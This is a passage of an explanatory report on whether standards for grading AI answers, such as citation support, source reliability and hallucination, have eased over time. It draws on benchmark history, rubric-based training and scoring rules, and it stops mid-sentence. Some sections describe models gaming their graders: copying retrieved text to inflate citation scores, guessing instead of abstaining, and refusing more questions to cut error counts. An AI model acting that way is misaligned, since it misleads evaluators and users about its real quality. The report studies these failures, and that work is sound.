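# Whether the criteria for judging AI answers have drifted toward what models can already meet

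## The different standards an AI answer can be held to

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind the written summaries that now appear above web search results. Many of them search the web before answering and include links in the answer. Researchers, companies and outside testers grade these answers against criteria, the stated conditions an answer must meet to count as good. The criteria usually have names like "factual", "grounded" and "well sourced", but the requirements behind those names differ between tests and have changed as the models have changed. One suspicion is that the requirements have moved toward what current models can already meet, so that graders who might once have asked whether a source deserved trust now check only that the link opens, or that the linked page contains the claim.

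### One answer and seven demands

Take an invented case. A parent asks a chatbot when a baby can first eat peanut. The reply is: "Babies can start eating peanut at around six months, and starting early lowers the risk of peanut allergy." One link follows. A grader could require any of these things:

1. A citation is present. The answer has a link, so it passes, wherever the link leads.
2. The citation exists. The answer fails if the link leads to an error page or names a journal article that nobody wrote.
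3. The cited page is on the topic. A real page about peanut farming fails.
4. The cited page supports the claim. A hospital page on the symptoms of peanut allergy is on the topic, but it may contain nothing about when to start.
5. The source is reliable for this question. A snack company's parenting blog might contain the claim word for word. That would do for a recipe, but it is weak ground for a medical decision.
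6. The claim is true.
7. Nothing important is missing.

An answer can cite a reliable source and still be wrong, as advice about peanuts shows. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended holding peanut back until age three, as *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* recounts. Suppose the chatbot had told the parent to wait until three and had linked to that recommendation. The link would work, the page would support the claim, and the publisher would be a respected medical body, but the advice would be wrong. A trial published in 2015 had some high-risk infants eat peanut regularly and others avoid it. Among the 530 children with a negative skin test at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders had a peanut allergy at age five, against 1.9% of the eaters. Togias, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut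 allergy in the United States*, turned that result into official advice, and Ebere-Bank, Soyemi and Arcia-Diaz (2026), in *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*, still describe early introduction as the standard of care. A strict grader could reply that a recommendation from 2000 is no longer a reliable source for this question. The failure would then count as one of reliability, but only a grader who already knew the current advice would catch it.

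The original answer is true but omits information that matters for a baby's safety. Togias and colleagues recommend that doctors strongly consider allergy testing before an infant with severe eczema or an egg allergy first eats peanut. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* specifies "non-choking forms" of peanut, whereas the chatbot's answer doesn't rule out giving a six-month-old a whole nut.

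A claim can also be true while its citation fails to back it. If the chatbot had linked its correct advice to the page on symptoms, the parent would have good advice but no way to check it. This is common. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, published by The Decoder, reports a test by the AI startup Oumi of the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. When Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully back them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google disputes the study. If the figures hold, whether AI Overviews got better or worse depends on whether they are scored on truth or on how well their links support them.

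Other measurements also show scores dropping as the standard gets stricter. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in research reports by 14 models. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored 100% on whether the links worked, 93.7% on whether the pages were on topic and 47.7% on whether they supported the claims. In the biomedical audit *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an LLM grader looked only at citations to real papers and trials. It found that 41.2% of those citations from DeepSeek-V4 and 29.8% from Qwen3.6 fully supported the claim.

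Onweller and colleagues did not grade whether the sources were trustworthy. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did so in *Verified Misguidance*, using 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. They describe a medical query for which one model cites a government health agency and another cites a personal wellness blog, though the two answers may look identical. In their data, 30.6% of citations distorted the source and 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject. A grader who checked only whether the source supported the answer would have passed the 19.8% of citations that failed on suitability alone. Most tests do not measure source reliability at all, and this suitability score measures it only roughly. The score depends on the type of publication, so an excellent medical blog scores worse than a careless official page.

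So only some of the demands on the list build on one another. A page has to open before anyone can judge its topic, and a page on the wrong topic cannot support the claim. The later demands are independent, so an answer can fail on reliability while passing on truth, or the reverse. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) adds a separate demand, that the citation reflect how the model arrived at its answer. A model would fail this demand if it produced the peanut advice from memory and then found a page that happened to match.

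### How an evaluation is made

An evaluation turns demands like these into a number. A "benchmark" is an evaluation that others can reuse. The makers start with a set of questions. For each question they write either a reference answer, which they consider right, or a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A model answers the questions, a grader compares each answer with the reference or the rubric, and the score is usually an average. The grader may be a person, a simple program that looks for matching words, or another LLM. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. It receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and outputs a verdict.

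Human graders are expensive and word-matching is crude, so the research organization RAND has studied LLM graders. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) say that grading by LLMs against rubrics is already standard practice, although the terminology is inconsistent. But consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute.

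Oumi's test of Google is a small, complete example of the procedure. A program ran searches, took a screenshot of each AI Overview, converted it to text and collected the linked pages. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the answer was correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the linked pages supported each sentence. Oumi then combined these verdicts with a hand-checked accuracy rate for the judges.

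*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and names their parts. The phenomenon is what the makers want to know about, the task is what the model has to do, the metric is how they score the answer, and the claim is what they conclude. "Factually accurate" is a phenomenon and "agrees with our reference answer" is a metric, and an answer can meet one without meeting the other. A grader with a reference answer from 2005 would probably have marked the invented peanut advice wrong. Among the benchmarks whose makers defined the phenomenon, 47.8% had a contested definition.

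Suppose the rubric for the peanut question has four items worth one point each: the answer gives an age of about six months, states that early introduction lowers the risk, advises seeing a doctor first if the baby has severe eczema or egg allergy, and warns against whole nuts. The invented answer meets only the first two, so it scores two out of four. If the rubric's makers delete the other two items, the same answer scores 100%. A change like this, which makes a criterion easier for the same answer to pass, is called an easing, and a change that makes it harder is called a hardening.

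### Three ways a standard can change

The makers of a test can redefine the criterion. Definitions of "hallucination", the usual word for content that an LLM makes up, have become both broader and narrower. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word originally covered output with no basis in the document given to the model, then expanded to include any fluent but false statement about the world as models became more capable. *HalluLens* (2025) limits the word to output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. Under that definition, a model with old pediatric handbooks in its training data could tell a parent to wait until age three without hallucinating. *HalluLens* would still count the answer as a failure of factuality, which it treats separately.

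The wording of a grader's instructions can have the same effect as an explicit redefinition. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for answers that a grader checks against a short reference. Under "reference faithfulness", an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under "factual correctness", it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and false. If the reference is "around six months" and the chatbot adds the true figures from the 2015 trial, its answer fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. The researchers had people label 900 real answers for factual correctness, then gave LLM judges instructions in each wording. For most pairings of a judge with an answering model, the verdicts matched the human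 labels more closely under the factual-correctness wording.

A second way to change the standard is to keep the definition but change the questions. Answers that passed before would still pass, but a score of 90% no longer means the same thing. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises benchmark makers to start with questions on which the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. It treats a benchmark that launches with a top score of 80% as already dead, because that score is too close to the maximum. Makers who follow this advice deliberately make tests harder, but they could raise scores just as easily by quietly dropping the questions that models keep failing.

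Graders can also interpret the same rule differently, even when the questions stay the same. The word "supports" leaves a lot of room for judgment. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had human graders choose between full, partial and no support, and a generous grader will see full support where a stricter one sees partial. LLM judges differ too. When two of them assessed Qwen3.6's citations for *OpenBioRQ*, one found that 20.2% pointed to the wrong paper, and the other found 13.0%. Switching from the harsher judge to the milder one between two editions of a test would make Qwen's wrong citations seem to fall by about a third. Individual graders can even change their standards as they work through the answers, an effect called "criteria drift".

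### How to recognize the suspected drift

Any of these changes may be reasonable. The suspicion concerns a particular kind of change, and it has four marks:

- The evaluators keep the same word.
- The word now requires less.
- The part they gave up is something that current models do badly.
- They do not announce the change.

All four have to be present. *HalluLens* keeps an old term and arguably gives it a less demanding meaning, but it argues for that narrower meaning openly and asks for separate tests of factuality. Onweller and colleagues are a more awkward case because they call their support check "factual accuracy", although a page can support a false claim. A reader who saw only the headline figures could easily take the score for a measure of truth. But their paper explains exactly what the check involves, and models did worst on it, with the leading ones scoring between 39% and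 77%. The check also had no stricter predecessor, and a narrow criterion is evidence of drift only if someone can point to an earlier, wider one.

The hardest thing to establish is probably that a criterion was changed because of models' weaknesses. This requires a record of what models were failing at when the criterion changed, and even suggestive timing doesn't prove the motive. It is easier to check whether the change was disclosed. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who revises an existing dataset explain the modifications and compare results on the new and old versions. When dataset makers do this, readers can see whether the test became easier.

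### Three views of what has happened

One view is that evaluators have eased their criteria, settling for checks they could run and standards models could approach while still using the broader terms. Software can check whether a link opens, and an LLM judge can compare a claim with a page, but deciding whether a source deserves trust on a medical question takes knowledge of medicine. Seo and colleagues lend this view some support. They observe that existing tools test either a citation's fidelity or a source's general quality, and so miss a source that is wrong for the question at hand. Their observation doesn't explain how this gap arose, though.

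A much older complaint is the opposite one, that people move the goalposts away from machines, so that a skill stops counting as intelligence once a computer has it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people do this to preserve humanity's distinction. Chess mattered less to the discussion after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the achievement barely made the news. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) presents the complaint alongside a more charitable explanation, that revised tests may reflect a better understanding of intelligence. Both explanations concern what counts as "intelligence", and people could be raising that standard while lowering the one for calling an answer "well sourced". The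 wider meaning of "hallucination" and the advice to start benchmarks near zero are more relevant here because both concern how evaluators grade answers.

On the third view, a narrow criterion is an honest measurement of one component. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test for support that many later evaluators have used. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately left the quality of P to other measures, and noted that a working system could select its sources for trustworthiness. Liu and colleagues adopted the test and wrote that "verifiability is not factuality". They reasoned that it is difficult to settle whether a claim is true for all but the simplest claims, whereas a supporting citation lets readers check the source and decide for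 themselves. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the components of a phenomenon separately. This is a good defense of each narrow test but a weaker defense of the field, because it depends on somebody measuring the other components. If nobody does, readers will take a score for support as a score for the whole answer.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this dispute. Arguments about incentives can show that evaluators had reasons to ease or harden their criteria, but not that they did so. Benchmark papers and the documents that developers publish with new models are dated, so a reader can check whether a term stayed in use while its requirements shrank, and whether anyone mentioned the change, but these texts seldom explain why it happened. Experiments on graders give better evidence about causes, because a researcher can vary which answers people or LLM judges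 see and check whether their criteria shift, although a shift within one session is weak evidence of a shift across a field. Re-scoring the same answers under an older and a newer criterion separates easier grading from better answers and measures its effect on scores. Audits by journalists, lawyers, doctors and researchers apply standards that those professions developed for human work. They can show that a benchmark's "well sourced" requires less than a newsroom's or a clinic's, but that gap may have existed from the start, so showing a change requires audits from different years.

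## Why evaluators might ease their criteria, and why they might harden them

### What each check costs

Some checks on a citation cost far more than others. A short script can count working links, but judging whether a source is reliable can take an expert who knows which medical bodies have updated their advice on peanuts. On a fixed budget, cheap checks will become common and expensive ones will stay rare, even if everyone involved thinks reliability matters.

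Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that fits this pattern in *DR Tulu*. They used reinforcement learning to train an open model to write long reports with citations. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One part of the score is a fixed reward for citations. 40% of this reward comes from software that checks whether each citation label matches a stored passage, and the other 60% comes from an LLM judge that decides whether the cited passages are relevant and support the claims. An answer whose citations all match stored passages but support nothing therefore earns 0.4 out of 1. The reward does not depend on how reliable the source is, so a supporting passage earns the same whether it comes from a clinical trial or a snack company's blog.

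The researchers did care about reliability. When they had GPT-5 write example answers for an earlier stage of training, they told it to "Prefer authoritative sources". They also worked with medical experts to build a test on genetic diseases, and one of its criteria is whether an answer includes the type of evidence the question asks for. That test has 47 questions, whereas the reinforcement learning used about 9,000. An LLM wrote separate criteria for each training question, and some of these may have rewarded good sources, but the citation reward itself had no term for source quality.

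Cheaper grading can also push standards up. Shao and colleagues first used OpenAI models to write and apply the criteria, and after 1,000 training steps their model had gained an average of 5.7 points across four benchmarks. When they gave both jobs to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the gain was still 4.4 points. If small models can grade this well, evaluators who could once afford only to count working links can now also check whether the sources support the claims. Checking reliability remains expensive, but evaluators can't have given up a check they could never afford. Cost therefore better explains why a criterion was narrow from the start than why it became narrower.

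A criterion that is easier to check may also be harder to pass. *EvoLM* (2026) describes a model that learned to write rubrics and earned more reward when they widened the gap between an LLM judge's scores for better and worse answers. The share of criteria that were bare labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Small judge models are unreliable at overall judgments and do better when they can match an answer against something concrete. For the peanut question, that would mean replacing "accurate" with "gives an age of about six months". The second criterion takes less judgment to apply, and a wrong answer is less likely to pass.

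### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

Evaluators may also drop a criterion because it does not distinguish between answers. If a share p of the answers pass a criterion and score 1, and the rest score 0, the variance of the scores, a measure of how much they differ, is p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers pass, and zero when all or none pass.

Take eight answers to the peanut question and three criteria:

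| Criterion | Answers that pass | p | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link opens | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| The page supports the claim | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The source is reliable for a medical question | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

A filter that keeps only criteria on which scores vary removes both the trivial criterion and the one no model met, leaving the middle one. The four better answers rise from 67% to 100%, though all four cite an unsuitable source, and the other four fall from 33% to zero. The average stays at 50%, so a reader who watched only the average would not notice the change. This can happen even if nobody wants an easier test.

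Designers of reinforcement learning have a practical reason to use such a filter. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the others written for the same question. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that a group of answers with equal scores therefore contributes nothing to learning, however high the scores are.

DR Tulu's training applies this filter, but only to criteria added during training. Before training, an LLM writes a set of criteria for each question from the results of a web search, and these are never removed. During training, an LLM reads the latest group of answers and proposes more criteria. Its prompt includes the instruction "Exclude generic criteria applying equally to all responses". The program then scores the answers, deletes every added criterion on which they all score the same, and keeps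 those with the widest spread of scores, up to a fixed number. So an added criterion that no answer meets is deleted, just like one that every answer meets. But a demand for reliable sources stays if it is in the original set. The LLM could also propose a deleted criterion again once at least one answer in a group meets it.

Whether this eases or hardens the rubric overall depends on which kind of criterion the filter usually removes. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, groups had identical scores because every answer now met every criterion, and almost never because the rubric rejected everything. *RARE* (2026), on training a model to write scripts, reports a similar trend. As training went on, more and more of the original criteria had at some point given full credit to all eight scripts in a group.

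This suggests that the filter mostly removes criteria that models already meet, which makes the remaining rubric harder. But a count of groups with identical scores can miss the case in the table. The four answers with support outscore the four without it, so the group has useful variation, and the count would not show that every answer fails the reliability criterion.

Some newer methods treat unmet criteria differently from outgrown ones. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a criterion doesn't count toward the current score if all answers score the same on it, but the system permanently removes only criteria that every answer meets. An unmet criterion can therefore count again later. *RuACT* (2026) keeps an outgrown criterion but splits its weight in the score between it and up to three finer ones. At least one answer must meet each finer criterion, and at least one must miss it. This method deliberately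 hardens the criteria but still excludes any new criterion that no current answer meets.

All of these methods change the criteria used in training. Shao and colleagues reported their results on four outside benchmarks, with rubrics that people had written or checked, so the deletions did not make the published tests easier. The filter would ease a public standard only if benchmark makers chose their criteria the same way. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* instead recommends hard benchmarks, with top scores starting between 0.1% and 10%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the variance is about 0.001, so a strict variance filter would probably remove such questions.

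### Criteria that change while the words stay the same

A criterion can also change without anyone editing it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this "semantic drift" and give three causes. First, as a model improves, the judge applies the criterion to different answers, and "factual accuracy" may mean something else when most answers are correct. Second, the model may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. Third, if developers retrain the judge along with the model, it may start to apply the same words differently. Semantic drift covers changes across a whole training process, unlike criteria drift in individual graders.

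The second cause is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that copies retrieved text word for word because this raises its score for citation precision. The criterion stays the same and the answers change to fit it, which is the reverse of the suspected drift. The reader is still misled, because a high citation score is now weaker evidence of the report's quality. The natural remedy is to harden the rubric, and DR Tulu's training allows this by letting the LLM add criteria that penalize such copying.

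Shan and Shao count this kind of over-optimization as an established finding, but describe semantic drift as their own synthesis of the literature. Their "direct evidence" for semantic drift is weak. In their example, from *EvoLM*, a criterion such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" was replaced by one that specified the answer, 144. Because the wording changed, the example doesn't show the same words coming to mean something else.

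They also propose a way to measure drift. A judge scores a fixed set of answers at the start of training and again later, and the drift is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. They say "its empirical validation remains open". The measure can also miss the kind of drift this report is about, in which judges become more lenient. If a judge's scores for four answers rise from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge has become more lenient toward every answer, but the correlation is perfect and the measured drift is zero. Comparing the average scores would reveal the change.

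### Credit for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward bluffing over saying "I don't know". A correct answer usually earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

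A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and abstaining is better. In general, with a penalty of L points and a chance p of being right, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes it worth guessing above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

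Test makers can create the same incentive by scoring errors at zero and giving credit for abstentions. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The penalty hardens the criteria by lowering the score for wrong answers, while the credit eases them by raising the score for abstentions. Both lead a well-informed model to behave the same way, so it isn't always meaningful to ask whether a change made a test easier without saying for which answers.

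In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of score affects a developer's decisions. They gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI. Then they added a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the score included a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. Gemini's went from 0.43 to 0.52, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues add that developers in effect optimize for test scores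 throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms, which means Goodhart's law can apply to public benchmarks too.

Their remedy is an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust. Models have so far made poor use of it. The four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored better by never answering. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), adding an instruction to use their confidence to avoid the penalty barely changed models' behavior.

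In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested small open models to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who reported only the abstention rate could mistake the models' response to the wording for caution.

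*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule gives a model a reason to weigh its chance of being right, but no information about what that chance is. A test that is more lenient toward abstention can be gamed too. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), claims to have reduced hallucination often amount to making the model refuse more questions. It recommends plotting how much useful answering a model must give up to reach each error rate.

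Some papers also object to the explanation itself. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination is built into the architecture of language models and will persist whatever the incentives. This is somewhat unfair to Kalai and colleagues, who spend about half of their 2025 paper deriving errors from the first stage of training, before benchmarks play a role. OpenAI's web summary of that paper, *why language models hallucinate*, does deny that hallucinations are inevitable, saying that a model can abstain when it is unsure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects more precisely that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate the two by experiment.

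Even if these objections are right and architecture explains most of the errors, right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing. But Kalai and colleagues do not show that these benchmarks ever penalized errors and then stopped, so the grading doesn't count as a case of easing. Their examples of abandoned penalties come from exams for people, the American SAT, AP and GRE, which used to take off points for wrong answers.

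### Whose interest a criterion serves

Developers choose, fund and publish many of the tests of their own products, and they can leave out a measure on which a product does badly. This seems a reason to expect easier criteria. A developer benefits most, however, from a criterion that its own model meets and its rivals' models fail, and that criterion may be strict.

DR Tulu averaged 65.6 on its four benchmarks, against 50.0 for the best earlier open system, Tongyi DeepResearch. About two thirds of that lead came from one benchmark, SQAv2, where DR Tulu scored 88.3 and Tongyi scored 46.5. SQAv2 grades citations, and none of the earlier open systems produced any. It also draws on earlier work by Asai, one of DR Tulu's lead authors. Requiring citations clearly suited the developers, but it is also a sensible requirement for a research report.

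Kalai and colleagues called for stricter grading in 2025, even though three of the four worked at OpenAI. Stricter grading could benefit the company. On plain accuracy, its older model o4-mini slightly beat the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini came out ahead. Against Google, however, the stricter score made OpenAI look worse. In the standard setting, GPT-5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 22 points on accuracy and by 38 points with a penalty of one point per error. The comparison wasn't controlled, but the researchers published it anyway. A test's source of funding is a reason to look closely at its criteria, but a poor guide to whether they are too easy.

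### Pressure to harden

Benchmark makers have strong reasons to make tests harder. If every leading model scores 98%, the differences between them may be little more than noise, and a test that cannot rank models is of little use. Makers therefore want headroom, the gap between the best current score and the maximum. *SimpleQA Verified* sought headroom when revising SimpleQA. Developers want something similar in training. *RARE* stopped training at three points and continued from each with either the old rubric or an updated one. After 20 more steps, the updated rubric had led to better scripts in all three cases, according to measures that did not change.

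Rivals and outsiders also have reasons to harden criteria. A startup that finds unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews will get more attention than one that finds nothing wrong, and an academic who shows a famous model failing has an easier paper to write. These incentives help expose weaknesses that a developer might leave out, but they also reward criteria stricter than any user needs, so a harsher test is not necessarily better.

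A demand for headroom doesn't guarantee stricter criteria, either. Benchmark makers can create headroom by asking harder questions while leaving the grading unchanged, or even relaxing it. A benchmark could ask about very obscure facts, check only that the cited pages support the answers, and still produce low scores. Those scores would make the standard look high, even though graders wouldn't check whether the sources were trustworthy.

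Evaluators face pressure both to ease and to harden their criteria, and theory alone can't show which pressure prevailed in a particular case. Records could help, because each explanation would leave different evidence. If evaluators dropped a criterion because of its cost, they should have dropped other expensive criteria too, including ones that models met easily. If a filter for variance removed it, all or none of the answers should have been passing at the time. From a log that records only "zero variance", a reader can't tell whether the criterion had become too easy for models or they had never met it. If self-interest was the reason, the people who dropped the criterion should be people whose own model did badly on it. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs at least two dated versions of the grading instructions and, for whatever differs between them, the pass rate at the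 time of the change.

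## How research benchmarks have defined a well-sourced answer

### Strict and lenient scoring

Researchers were grading machine answers together with their sources more than twenty years before ChatGPT. NIST runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their search systems on shared questions and documents and NIST's assessors judge the results. In 1999 TREC added a question-answering track, in which systems answered each question with a short answer and a document that was supposed to support it.

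In the following year's round, TREC-9, assessors marked each pair correct, incorrect or "not supported", which meant that the answer was right but its document did not back it up. According to TREC's *QA Judgments*, strict scoring counted an unsupported answer as wrong, and lenient scoring counted it as correct. A system with five correct answers, two unsupported and three incorrect would have scored 50% under the strict rule and 70% under the lenient one.

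Even strict scoring did not require the answer to be true. Under TREC's rules that year, assessors accepted an answer that its document supported "even if document is wrong". A system that advised withholding peanut until age three, and returned the American pediatricians' recommendation from 2000, would have passed. Assessors also did not rate how trustworthy the documents were. They had less need to, because systems could return documents only from a collection chosen by the organizers, which in 2006 consisted of English news articles. A chatbot that searches the open web chooses its own sources, which may include a snack company's blog.

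TREC made its rule for correct answers stricter in 2006. Dang, Lin and Kelly write in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* that assessors used to accept "Ronald Reagan" as the current US president if the system returned a document from 1987, even when newer documents named George Bush. From 2006 such an answer was only "locally correct", and the main score counted only "globally correct" answers, which no later document in the collection contradicted. The old peanut advice would now have failed if the collection also held the newer guidelines. Dang and colleagues explained that users want the best answer in the collection, not just any answer that some document supports. But the rule was based on date, not quality, so a careless later article could apparently disqualify an answer from a careful earlier one.

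### Credibility in health searches

TREC's assessors began to rate the credibility of sources in 2019, in a new track on health decisions. Systems returned ranked lists of web pages for questions such as whether exercise can treat scoliosis. In introducing the track, TREC questioned whether searchers can tell authoritative information from unreliable information, and cited research in which wrong search results led people to wrong decisions. Assessors noted what each relevant page claimed about the treatment and whether the page was credible, yes or no, according to TREC's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* (2020). The organizers then compared the claims with accepted medical opinion, so they had separate data on credibility and truth. The track graded pages rather than written answers, so it did not test whether citations supported claims.

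The 2021 round replaced the yes-or-no judgment with three grades: low, good and excellent. TREC (2021) told assessors to look for a qualified author, a reputable publisher and references to medical research, and to mark down advertising, personal blogs and forum posts. According to Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, a useful page of excellent credibility ranked above a very useful page of good credibility if both had the correct answer. Among pages with the wrong answer, the most credible counted as the most harmful, presumably because readers would be more likely to believe them.

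Ordinary keyword search did poorly by this standard. Its results matched the ideal ranking of harmful pages (0.144) more closely than the ideal ranking of helpful ones (0.122). When one team ran a keyword search over a smaller collection meant to contain only credible health pages, the match with the helpful ranking rose to 0.164 and the match with the harmful one fell to 0.123. Part of the rise was to be expected, since the helpful ranking rewards credible pages. The lower harmful score is better evidence that choosing sources for credibility also keeps out some wrong advice.

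The finer grades may have taken a lot of time to assign. NIST's assessors ran out of time after 35 of the 50 topics, and Clarke and colleagues list three possible reasons: the new credibility scale, page texts that were hard to read, and too broad a definition of usefulness.

TREC (2022) dropped the separate credibility grade and made credibility part of the grade "very useful", which a page could earn through a detailed answer, an apparently credible source or both. Assessors then compared pairs of pages that had the correct answer, and could consider trustworthiness among other factors. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, therefore lists only two judged aspects, usefulness and the page's answer.

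The definition of "credible" also became looser. Under the 2021 instructions, a page that contradicted well-known medical consensus was not credible. In September 2022, about halfway through the judging, the organizers wrote to assessors that a page was credible if it inspired confidence in its answer. They added that a page recommending bleach injections could be credible if it was clearly written and cited many studies.

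This only partly resembles the suspected drift. The published instructions included a note that the usefulness grades had changed. A page recommending bleach could not benefit from the looser definition, because its wrong answer still put it at the bottom of the ranking. The records suggest that the organizers were worried about the assessors' workload, not about systems that kept choosing poor sources. NIST assessed 45 of the 50 topics that year, the track's last.

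### Why graders wanted references

Meanwhile, language models had started to search the web themselves. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a simple text browser, quote from pages and write an answer with references. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers to the same question. Their instructions emphasized that answers should be relevant, coherent and "supported by trustworthy references", so the reliability of sources was part of the standard for one of the first web-searching chatbots.

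Nakano and colleagues wanted references mainly because these made factual accuracy easier to judge. Claims can be technical or vague, and checking them often takes expertise even with a search engine. Judging whether a set of passages supports a claim is much easier. Writing a clear procedure for doing so is also easier, and this makes graders agree more often. Nakano and colleagues had no similarly easy way to judge whether sources were trustworthy. They describe rating sources as a difficult judgment, did not expect everyone to agree with their choices, and ask for research across disciplines to develop better criteria.

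WebGPT did not fully learn this part of the standard. Nakano and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, but it sometimes quoted "highly unreliable sources". One answer included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers suggested training on more questions of this kind and paying close attention to how labellers judged trustworthiness.

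In one of WebGPT's main evaluations, people preferred its answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, but the researchers had removed all references because Reddit answers seldom have any. They kept the references when they compared WebGPT's answers with those of people who had used the same browser, and WebGPT won 56% of the time. Because WebGPT was compared with different answers each time, the gap between the two results doesn't show how much the references affected people's preferences.

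In their 2022 description of Google's dialogue model LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues also required reliable sources, counting a claim about the world as "grounded" if "authoritative external sources" could support it. Google's later FACTS Grounding benchmark uses "grounding" more narrowly, to mean that an answer sticks to a document supplied with the question. Because the model doesn't choose the document, there is no choice of source to grade. A reader who knows the term from LaMDA could still expect the FACTS score to measure whether authoritative sources support the answer.

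When Menick and colleagues presented DeepMind's GopherCite in 2022, their criteria for judging answers did not include source quality. Human raters judged whether an answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quoted passage supported it. Menick and colleagues warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a test of support that Rashkin and colleagues published in 2021, also left out source quality.

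### Citation recall and precision

In 2023 Liu and colleagues used the AIS test to define two scores that many later benchmarks have adopted in some form. Citation recall measures how much of the answer has support:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need support

Nearly every statement needs support under their rules, even "The Pope is Catholic". The exceptions are remarks by the chatbot about itself and questions to the user. Citation precision measures how many of the citations do their job:

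citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. This lets an answer combine information from several pages without losing points.

Suppose the chatbot gives a longer answer about peanuts:

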